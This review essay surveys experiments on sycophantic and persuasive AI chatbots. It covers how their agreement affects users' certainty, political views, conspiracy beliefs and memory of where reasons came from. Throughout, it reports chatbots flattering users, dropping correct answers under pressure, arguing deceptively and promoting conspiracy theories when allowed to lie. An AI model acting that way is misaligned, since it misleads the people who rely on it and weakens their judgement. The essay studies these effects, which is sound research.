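The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own lives, even though they had a whole conversation rather than a single reply. This may be because they had already formed a view and knew far more about their own conflicts than a short description could tell them.

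We can't tell from these figures how much affirmation alone did, because the comparison group always received criticism. According to Scientific American, the comparison chatbot in the imagined disputes was told to be critical but polite. Suppose people in the third experiment would have rated themselves 5 out of 7 without any conversation. If affirmation raised this to 5.2 and criticism lowered it to 4.2, the difference would be one point, and most of it would be due to the criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and they note that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. If so, an assistant that simply doesn't object may have much the same effect as one that agrees.

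Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues did build a neutral AI for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by having a second model remove affirming language from the replies. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people each had one conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI were no more inclined to blame the other person than those who talked to the neutral one, and no less inclined to consider that person's perspective. Blaming someone else is slightly different from feeling in the right, but we expect the two to go together, so this result suggests that criticism accounts for a good part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

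Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics where approval could do some harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than those with the challenging AI, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Their certainty didn't grow over the three weeks.

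This is some evidence against the spirals in the mathematical models, but it doesn't test them closely. The AI had no memory of earlier sessions, and participants picked a topic from a list of 16 each time, so few would have built up a single belief over many conversations.

People who used the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than people who used either of the other AIs. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with it strengthened participants' feeling that they had talked the matter through enough, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort. The user in the office quarrel would be less likely to ask the colleague who was at the meeting if they felt this way, even if the assistant hadn't made them any surer of their suspicion. However, participants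 in the three-week study didn't spend less time with other people, so we don't know whether they consulted anyone less.

### Politics and policy

Steve Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the views of one group and to question those of another. They gave it no such instructions for a third group, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

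Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that questioned people's views had the opposite effect. These experiments provide better evidence than Cheng and colleagues' that affirming conversations can raise certainty, because participants gave ratings before and after the conversation and the control group discussed something irrelevant. But the chatbots had this effect only when specially instructed. Conlon and Schwardmann, who discuss these experiments, report that standard models had no effect.

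Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same effect after three weeks and found no significant difference from the neutral AI. Their participants discussed personal decisions rather than politics, and they measured self-image at the end of the study rather than straight after one conversation.

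Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found much less effect on opinions. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user produced new evidence or a good reason. A mildly sycophantic version was told to be supportive and criticise only very gently, and a strongly sycophantic version was told to agree even at the cost of accuracy. The fourth had no special instructions. Each of the 200 participants discussed three proposals with one version: stronger moderation of social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics.

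| Version of the AI | Opinion changed | Opinion moved further from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions (p = .671). But this measure is poorly suited to detecting the effect of agreement, because a chatbot that made a third of its users more extreme would score the same as one that made a third more moderate. The figures for opinions moving further from neutral are more relevant, and these are lower for the objective version. Naveed and Fain don't test this difference, however, and they had only about 50 people for each version. Their results are compatible with an effect like the one Rathje and colleagues found but don't confirm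 it.

Average confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. Talking a subject over may make people surer of their opinion even when the other party doesn't particularly agree, but we can't be certain without a comparison group that had no conversation. The odds of a fall in confidence were about five times as high with the objective version as with the uninstructed one, though this estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 1.9 to 13.6). A test for any difference among the four versions just missed the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple tests (p = .056). Oddly, confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the uninstructed one. Perhaps some people became suspicious of an AI that agreed with everything, but the difference may well be chance.

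### Problems with right answers

When a task has a right answer, we can see whether agreement leads people away from it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices used a chatbot to find faults in machine-learning programs. A highly sycophantic chatbot reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much, and they did poorly at the task. Most said they hadn't noticed any sycophancy. Like the chatbot that supplied number triples in the 2-4-6 task, this one could have corrected users' mistaken ideas but helped to preserve them.

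Naveed and Fain found no such drawback when people wrote emails. In their second study, 198 people drafted a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and a message to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They had to get feedback from the AI at least twice before revising each draft. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5, with no information about which version of the AI had helped. Grades rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and the final emails were about equally good with all four versions. People with the objective version added more words, about 15 on average compared with seven to nine for the others, but the extra words didn't noticeably improve the emails.

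The two tasks probably differ in how much people needed correcting. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that some participants may have found the emails fairly easy, in which case franker feedback would have helped them little. A novice with a broken program may be unable to discover a misconception unless the assistant mentions it, and would also struggle to notice the omission.

### Do the reasons or the affirmation change people's minds?

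In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues compared agreement backed by facts with agreement alone, using 1,183 people and chatbots running on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. According to Hedrih, some of the sycophantic chatbots and some of the disagreeable ones gave facts about the subject, while the rest only validated or disagreed. From this comparison, the researchers attributed the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were mainly to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment mainly to validation.

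This is the best direct evidence that argued agreement affects beliefs more than bare affirmation does. Both kinds of sycophantic chatbot took the user's side, so comparing them isolates the effect of adding facts. But the result doesn't show that anyone's vigilance failed, since a new and true fact is a good reason to become somewhat surer. People would be mistaken to treat facts the chatbot had picked to fit their views as a fair sample, but we can't tell from this experiment how many did.

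Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, similarly distinguished what an AI argues from how it manages the conversation. In their experiment, 616 people in Britain rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers either gave the AI no position or told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their views.

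Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI argued for it, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for that. When the AI had no assigned position, people moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The AI cited evidence in 98% of the conversations where it argued for "not far enough" and 88% of those where it argued for "too far". When arguing for "too far", it changed the subject and hedged more. It responded to the stated reasons of 92% of users who already shared the "too far" position, but only 24% of those who didn't.

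Another language model then read the transcripts and judged whether each conversation was sycophantic, meaning the AI reinforced the user's opinion and avoided really challenging it, sometimes by making its objections too weak to matter. Sycophantic conversations felt better to users, who also thought the AI agreed with them more and was more persuasive. But their opinions changed no more than other people's.

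The last result is weaker than it sounds. Frantzi and colleagues observed sycophancy but didn't assign it, so sycophantic conversations may have differed from the others in other ways. Between 87% and 98% of conversations in each condition were sycophantic, which left few others for comparison. The estimate is therefore so imprecise that sycophancy could be associated with about half a point of opinion change in either direction, which is larger than the AI's effect when it had no assigned position.

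Averaging over everyone could also hide an effect, since agreement should push feminists and their opponents in opposite directions. Frantzi and colleagues tested whether the association depended on people's initial opinions and found no significant evidence that it did (p = .154). If anything, people at opposite extremes finished slightly closer together after sycophantic conversations, so there is no sign here that sycophancy made people more extreme.

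This experiment supports the view that arguments change opinions, but users disagreed with many of the arguments. When the AI argued for "not far enough", it had a larger effect on people who had started out opposed. We can't assume that an argument for what someone already believes works equally well.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's data on conversations about decisions, the share of considerations favouring the user's initial leaning predicted final choices better than how much the chatbot agreed, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Considerations for and against that leaning had about equal influence, with a slight, non-significant advantage for those in favour (p = .09). This fits the parallel movement that Coppock found with political messages. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that support made criticism easier to accept. Their findings are only correlations, because they didn't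 control what the chatbot said in each conversation.

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people the same kind of verdict in either a friendly, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The sycophantic replies were much less likely to consider the other person's perspective, which is a kind of selective evidence.

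Agreement without reasons may affect people's beliefs more in a quarrel than in politics. If someone asks an AI whether they behaved badly, "you did nothing wrong" is some evidence even without reasons, because it is an outsider's judgement of how their behaviour looks. If they ask whether gun control works, an AI simply agreeing with them is much weaker evidence that they are right. The experiments on quarrels didn't compare agreement with and without reasons, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect came from the agreement alone.

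### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they compared the sycophantic AI with different alternatives. Its effects tend to look large when compared with those of a critical AI and small when compared with those of a neutral or ordinary one. An ordinary assistant is already quite agreeable, so a sycophantic one differs less from it. On one set of questions with two possible answers, Naveed and Fain found that their uninstructed version chose the answer matching the user's stated view 72% of the time. The strongly sycophantic version did so 90% of the time and the objective version 55%, close to the 50% expected of an AI that ignored the user's view.

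The comparison with criticism shows users what they lose by talking to an agreeable assistant instead of a frank friend. To learn whether the assistant leaves them worse off than keeping their thoughts to themselves, they need a comparison with people who had no conversation on the subject. Rathje and colleagues included such a group and found more certainty after sycophantic conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann also included one, but even their specially sycophantic chatbot didn't make people's choices more extreme.

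Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Measures of opinion miss people who become surer of a view they already held, and people who decide to send a complaint without becoming surer that it is fair. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who used the sycophantic AI had stronger intentions to follow its advice than those who used the neutral one, but they weren't significantly more certain of their views. If researchers looked only at whether people switched sides, agreement would seem harmless almost by definition, because an assistant that supports someone's view gives them no reason to switch.

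How much the topic matters is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann used 30 different tasks and found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between those with and without a correct answer. The chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together on 25 of the 30. The clearest sign of it pushing them further apart came from a task about how much to pay for two bags of coffee, but that result fell just short of significance. None of the tasks involved a participant's own friend or colleague, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that agreement may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity.

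Cheng and colleagues also chose their imagined disputes because other people thought the user was in the wrong. That is a sensible way to study unwarranted agreement, but it doesn't show how often agreement does harm in everyday use. An assistant that always takes the user's side will sometimes be right, so the overall harm depends on how many of the people who ask about a quarrel are at fault, which these experiments weren't designed to find out.

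These results show no sign that longer conversations have larger effects. The biggest effect came from reading a single reply, and twelve conversations over three weeks made people no more certain than a neutral AI did. But the experiments differ in so many other ways that we can infer little from them about length itself. In Naveed and Fain's study, the average discussion had only about three and a half exchanges. A fair test would have people return to the same grievance for weeks with an assistant that remembers what they said.

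Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, Frantzi and colleagues' conversations and all of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The effects may well run in the same direction with newer assistants, but their sizes need checking.

### Accuracy and approval

People can prefer an agreeable assistant even if it doesn't change their minds. Naveed and Fain tested their four versions on factual questions, with a user who repeatedly pressed for a different answer. They also had people rate the versions from 1 to 5 after discussing policy. The table gives some of the results.

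| Version of the AI | Right answers after pressure | Average rating given by users |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction, 3.73 for trust |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.41 for satisfaction, 4.26 for trust |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 4.47 for respect |

Without pressure, all four versions answered 53% to 54% of general knowledge questions correctly, so the instructions hadn't made any of them less accurate. They differed in how readily they changed a correct answer under pressure. Users rated the version least likely to do this as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the uninstructed version. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap.

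Nobody asked users to rate the factual tests, so they didn't knowingly choose wrong answers. The way the objective version disagreed may also have put people off. The researchers had told it to be respectful, but they didn't vary its tone separately from its agreement, so we can't tell whether people minded the disagreement or the tone.

Other experiments also found a preference for sycophantic AI. People in Cheng and colleagues' studies rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without saying which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose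 the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective.

The preference seems to level off. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the uninstructed version and either sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy slightly lowered their chatbot's ratings, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. Developers may gain little by making assistants more agreeable than they already are, but they could lose approval by making them much less agreeable.

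How highly people rate a reply or conversation is a poor guide to how much it has changed their minds. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, participants trusted a reply more and thought it was better when they believed a person had written it, but it affected their view of the dispute just as much when they believed it came from an AI. This is consistent with Mercier and Sperber's preliminary finding that distrust of a source did little to weaken its arguments. Frantzi and colleagues' participants found the AI about equally persuasive whichever position it argued for, although it changed opinions much more in one direction than the other.

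### Has anyone measured vigilance itself?

These experiments measured what people believed, intended or enjoyed. None measured vigilance directly, for example by planting flaws in agreeing arguments and counting how many users caught them.

The studies do contain some evidence about people's vigilance towards the source. Rathje and colleagues' participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the replies had more influence on participants who thought the adviser was objective. These findings, along with the novices who noticed nothing, suggest that many people either don't ask whether an assistant is taking their side or get the answer wrong.

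There is no comparable evidence about how people check what the assistant tells them. Changes in belief don't show this, because a user may become surer after checking the reasons carefully, and a user who was already as sure as possible may accept bad reasons without thought and show no change.

Researchers could test this more directly by adapting studies of how people judge arguments. They could give people on both sides of an issue the same arguments from an assistant, half of them sound and half with a planted flaw, and ask which ones they would reject. They would need to count the sound arguments people reject as well as the flawed ones. Suppose people reject 60% of flawed arguments and 35% of sound ones when the assistant disagrees with them, but 30% and 5% when it agrees. They would catch half as many flaws when it agrees, but the gap between the two rates would be 25 percentage points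 in both cases. This would mean they were more lenient when the assistant agreed with them, but not clearly worse at telling sound arguments from flawed ones. If they instead rejected 30% of flawed arguments and 28% of sound ones when it agreed, they would hardly be telling them apart.

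## If people are hard to persuade, why does AI argument move them?

No experiment on agreeable AI has counted how many bad arguments people catch. Research on persuasion comes a little closer, because it studies what changes people's minds when an AI argues for something they doubt or reject, sometimes with false claims. Hugo Mercier, who developed the argumentative theory of reasoning with Dan Sperber, holds that people are hard to persuade. The results of this research seem to conflict with his view, since a few minutes with a chatbot can shift political opinions by about nine points out of a hundred.

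### Mercier's case against gullibility

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that advertising, propaganda and religious campaigns rarely change public opinion much, and that people are too hard to influence. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that this is because people start with plausibility checking, which is much the same as the coherence checking in the 2010 theory. They reject claims that fail the check unless the speaker gives them a good argument or has earned their trust.

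Mass persuaders such as advertisers usually have no time for a real argument, and their audience suspects a conflict of interest. People therefore accept the message if it fits what they already think, and otherwise ignore it. They are more open in conversation. When people hear someone else's guess at the length of the Nile, they move their own about a third of the way towards it. If the two can talk, the one who knows more has more influence, because they can explain how they know.

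This theory suggests that agreeable AI is fairly harmless. Mercier says that fake news makes up at most a few percent of what circulates on social networks, and that its readers mostly have extreme views already. They seek it out because they agree with it, so it does little to change their views. By the same reasoning, an assistant that sides with the user in the office quarrel only repeats what they already think, and if their suspicion is wrong, the assistant didn't cause the mistake.

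The reasoning applies best to agreement without argument. Argued agreement also tells users things they hadn't thought of, such as that people seldom leave a co-author's name off by accident. A claim like this passes the plausibility check because it fits what the user already believes, so it needs neither a good argument nor a trusted source. People can also become more certain without changing sides, as they did after talking to Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbots. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* raises a broader objection. It accepts that people are far less gullible than they are reputed to be, but doubts that deception therefore rarely works.

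Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't worried about AI persuasion either, though he added that he knew little about language models. There is already more to read on any subject than anyone will read, so persuaders lack attention rather than text. If AI did improve on human persuaders, he expected the gain to come from answering each person's own objections, which a writer can't do in a book.

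### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 language models. The researchers had told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations took nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's position than people who had no such conversation.

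Talking to the AI persuaded people more than reading a message it had written. GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Using information about the participant, such as their age, party or reasons for their view, added only about 0.4 points. Mercier may have been right that answering objections matters, but a conversation also gives people more to read than a short message does.

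Maynard cites this research as showing that AI messages persuade better than human ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues had no human-written messages to compare. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) did compare AI with human campaigning. Some participants watched a person argue, in a video of up to a minute, that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with a chatbot. Compared with an unrelated video, the campaign video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. But the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so the result shows that a conversation persuaded more people than a short advertisement did, and doesn't establish that an AI would persuade better than a person given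 the same amount of time.

A second experiment, with 6,157 people, compared participants who watched an unrelated video with others who talked to a chatbot that opposed the view they had just given on immigration or the minimum wage. The share taking the chatbot's side rose by 12 points with Grok 4 and 19 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Voters seem harder to move on candidates than on policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

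These results contradict Mercier less than they seem to. A chatbot can present arguments that an advertisement leaves out, and the researchers paid participants for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with an AI. Inattention protects people much less when they bring their own problems to an assistant, because they want to hear the answer.

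### More claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the AI a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between conditions.

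A language model with web search rated 81% of these claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But changes that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other strategies. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

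| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change in opinion, those who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that more false ones made the AI more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones and starts using worse ones, and these don't put people off enough to cancel the gain from offering more facts.

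Chen and colleagues cast some doubt on the importance of facts. They gave newer models the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Across 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people's views changed. Views changed less when the chatbot rebutted people and more when it urged them to do something, such as sign a petition. These are only correlations, and the last could reflect reverse causation, since a chatbot may suggest a petition once someone already agrees.

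The case for facts rests on a very large experiment published in *Science*, but it may not apply equally to every model. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out a more general problem, which is that most persuasion studies can't show whether a model succeeds by working out what someone thinks or by supplying stock arguments and facts they hadn't heard.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

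In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a conversation of about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Participants first described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the model then tried to rebut that evidence. Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by people's needs for certainty or control, so we might expect it to be hard to change with factual argument.

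*Science* has since published an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan reports that the researchers found they had applied their criteria for including participants inconsistently. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses in the corrected data cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20%.

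Other experiments have found similar effects. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI fact-check claims of fraud in the 2020 US election in conversations with 1,802 Republicans who believed them. Participants became less confident in the claims, and arguments fitted to their values worked no better than arguments fitted to the information they had given. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people and found that the effect held under most of the changes. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the effect also doesn't depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine.

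If people could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones, it should be much easier for an AI to argue them out of a false theory than into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The AI substantially changed beliefs in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants found the AI more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory, and came away trusting AI more.

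Some results were more encouraging. Arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments for them did. A later correction reversed the effect of the arguments for the theories. People who had heard the case against a theory wrote much more accurate practice posts for social media, while hearing the case for it made little difference to people's posts. Most importantly, the AI became far less effective at promoting the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

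This suggests that people were responding to the content of the arguments, which were much weaker without the false claims. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, an assistant misled users with only true facts, but it could usually find a true fact that supported the wrong side. Good evidence for a false conspiracy theory may be scarce, which could explain why the results differ. In a quarrel between colleagues, by contrast, true details that fit either story are easy to find.

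### Can people spot a bad argument from an AI?

Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people judge whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI that sometimes gave the wrong verdict. A wrong verdict misled people more when the AI explained it than when it only called the headline true or false. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. But people found an explanation less credible when its reasons didn't logically support the verdict.

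People therefore seem to have some ability to notice bad logic, but they miss false premises more easily, as we would expect from coherence checking. Readers can judge from the text alone whether a reason supports a conclusion, but to judge whether the reason is true, they need to know the answer already or look it up. A deceptive AI can also choose whichever reasons would best support its verdict if they were true, while an honest one is limited to reasons that are true.

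A chatbot's manner can also affect trust. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested chatbots that gave false information, some more conversational than others. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people put more trust in the more conversational chatbots, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong". Such mistakes should have been easy to see, so a lack of time or knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

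### When the AI seems to be on the other side

People are more guarded when they think an AI belongs to the opposing political camp. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it over three rounds, with instructions not to invent evidence.

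Beforehand, a quarter of the participants read nothing. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased and that people shouldn't treat them as the final authority on disputed questions. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of these also read about links between that party and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with one of the party's leading politicians.

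Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale among people who read nothing. The table shows how much less it fell after each message, adjusted for topic and initial agreement.

| Message | Reduction in the AI's effect |
|---|---|
| AI systems may be biased | 0.03 points (not significant) |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.27 points |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party, with details about Altman | 0.34 points |

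The strongest message cut the AI's effect by 28%, and the share of people who gave up their belief completely fell from 34% to 22%. People who received this message wrote more and argued back more than the others, much like Edwards and Smith's students when they met an argument they disliked. Even so, nearly three quarters of the AI's effect remained, which fits Mercier and Sperber's view that a good argument keeps much of its force when it comes from a distrusted source.

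The general notice had almost no effect, but this may be because it was mild and didn't say which way the bias ran. If you don't know which way an adviser leans, you can't tell whether to trust a particular argument more or less. The result therefore doesn't establish that people are wary of a source mainly when it is on the other side.

Another result supports the conclusion more strongly. Messages saying that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party weakened its effect whether or not the participant's belief was typical of their own party. Some Republicans, for example, favoured rent control, a belief more typical of Democrats. When they read that ChatGPT leaned left and it then argued against rent control, it was arguing against its own supposed bias, which should have made it more convincing. People seem to have reacted to whose side the AI was on, without working out what its bias implied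 for the argument.

People can reason well about an adviser's motives in some settings. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes research in which a model of ideal reasoning best predicted how much people relied on advice. But it also reports that listeners didn't guard against speakers who anticipated how their words would be interpreted.

There is also some evidence that people find an AI more credible when it agrees with them. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to assess climate claims. Those who accepted the scientific consensus tended to find the claims and ChatGPT's responses more credible. If ChatGPT mostly repeated that consensus, they were trusting a source that agreed with them, though they may also have known enough to see that it was right.

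DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't tell any participants that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party. Adding a group who were told this wouldn't have shown how people treat an AI that agrees with them, because ChatGPT always argued against the participant, and criticism from an ally should be especially persuasive. To find out, researchers would need to tell people that an AI favours their side and then have it argue for what they already believe. If people guard only against opponents, being told this would make no difference or even make them surer, but if they guard against any kind of bias, they would discount the AI's arguments.

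### Is vigilance working, or can't it keep up?

We can read these experiments as good news about vigilance. People found explanations with bad logic less credible, and an AI restricted to the truth had trouble convincing them of false conspiracy theories. In the largest experiment, facts moved people more than stories or moral appeals. People who change their minds because of apparently good evidence aren't being gullible, even if some of it turns out to be false.

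The less comfortable reading is that people respond to reasons but can't check so many. In the most persuasive combination that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, the AI made 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven would be false. Conversations in their experiments averaged nine minutes, which would leave about 24 seconds per claim, including time to write replies. Properly checking even a few claims would take longer than the whole conversation.

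The number of claims is also poor evidence for the AI's position. The researchers had told the AI which side to take, and it could presumably have found about as many claims for the other side. Participants needed to compare the best evidence on each side, but they heard only one. Someone who learns an important new fact has good reason to change their mind, but a long list of facts is mostly evidence that language models can write long lists.

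Each reading seems right about a different part of the task. People have some skill at judging whether a reason supports a conclusion, but they usually have to trust that the reason itself is true, and an AI can supply reasons much faster than they can check them. We can't tell from Hackenburg and colleagues' results how much this misleads people. The results show that false claims gave the AI no added advantage, but not whether people found false claims less convincing than true ones, which would mean they were catching at least some of the false ones.

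### Why arguing against people says little about agreeing with them

Most participants in these experiments heard arguments against something they believed or about something they were unsure of. People usually look for flaws when they disagree, so the experiments tested vigilance under fairly favourable conditions. Even the ability to notice bad logic may not carry over to arguments that support what people already believe, since people in earlier experiments were poor at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they agreed with the conclusion.

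The size of the effects doesn't carry over to people who already agree, either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' average condition, people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. If half the participants had disagreed, the other half would have moved only about 3.6 points. Frantzi and colleagues also found a larger effect on opponents when their AI argued that feminism had not gone far enough. But, as with the minimum-wage videos, people who already agree may have little room to move on the scale, so a small change doesn't show that they examined the new arguments and found them weak.

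An AI that agrees with its user also has an easier job. It needs facts that withstand objections to change someone's mind about trade deficits, and the person can look those facts up afterwards. To support the user in the office quarrel, it needs only a few plausible remarks about how people behave, most of which the user can't check. It can therefore do without the long lists of facts that seem to make AI persuasive, and it may never say anything a fact-checker could mark as false.

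## Do people remember which reasons came from the AI?

The user in the office quarrel might later learn that the assistant sides with nearly everybody. To discount its reasons, they would need to remember which ones it gave.

### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that dominates research on this question. According to the framework, people infer where a memory came from from its qualities, such as sights and sounds, time and place, feelings, and any trace of the mental work of producing it. Someone who remembers struggling towards an idea will usually conclude that it was their own.

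People are likely to confuse two sources that leave similar memories. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of trying to remember whether a story about an alien invasion was in a tabloid or a news magazine. When the memory doesn't make the source clear, people rely on cues such as how familiar an idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. Ideas that come easily tend to feel like one's own.

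Confusion about where a reason came from is likely when an AI elaborates on a user's own idea. The AI's reasons concern the user's problem, often repeat the user's words, and appear within seconds of the user's thoughts, with no face or voice to mark them as someone else's. If a reason takes the user's thinking one step further, remembering reading it may be much like remembering thinking of it.

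People also tend to mistake other people's ideas for their own after working on them. In two studies reported in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark had participants either imagine ideas from an earlier session or think of ways to improve them. When participants tried to recall their own ideas a week later, improving ideas had doubled the rate at which they included someone else's. It made no difference whether they had improved the ideas for their own use or for an older adult's, so the confusion doesn't seem to depend on personal relevance. According to *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, Stark and colleagues found in 2007 that improving ideas caused such errors even when participants were explicitly asked about sources. In a chat, the assistant does much of the improving, so these findings apply best to a user who takes up one of its reasons and develops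 it, perhaps while drafting a complaint.

### A week after writing with a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues tested people's memory for work done with an AI. They gave 184 people in the United States and Britain eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants noted five ideas for each problem, using a few keywords for each idea, and then wrote a sentence about each one. They used text from a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, and worked alone on the rest.

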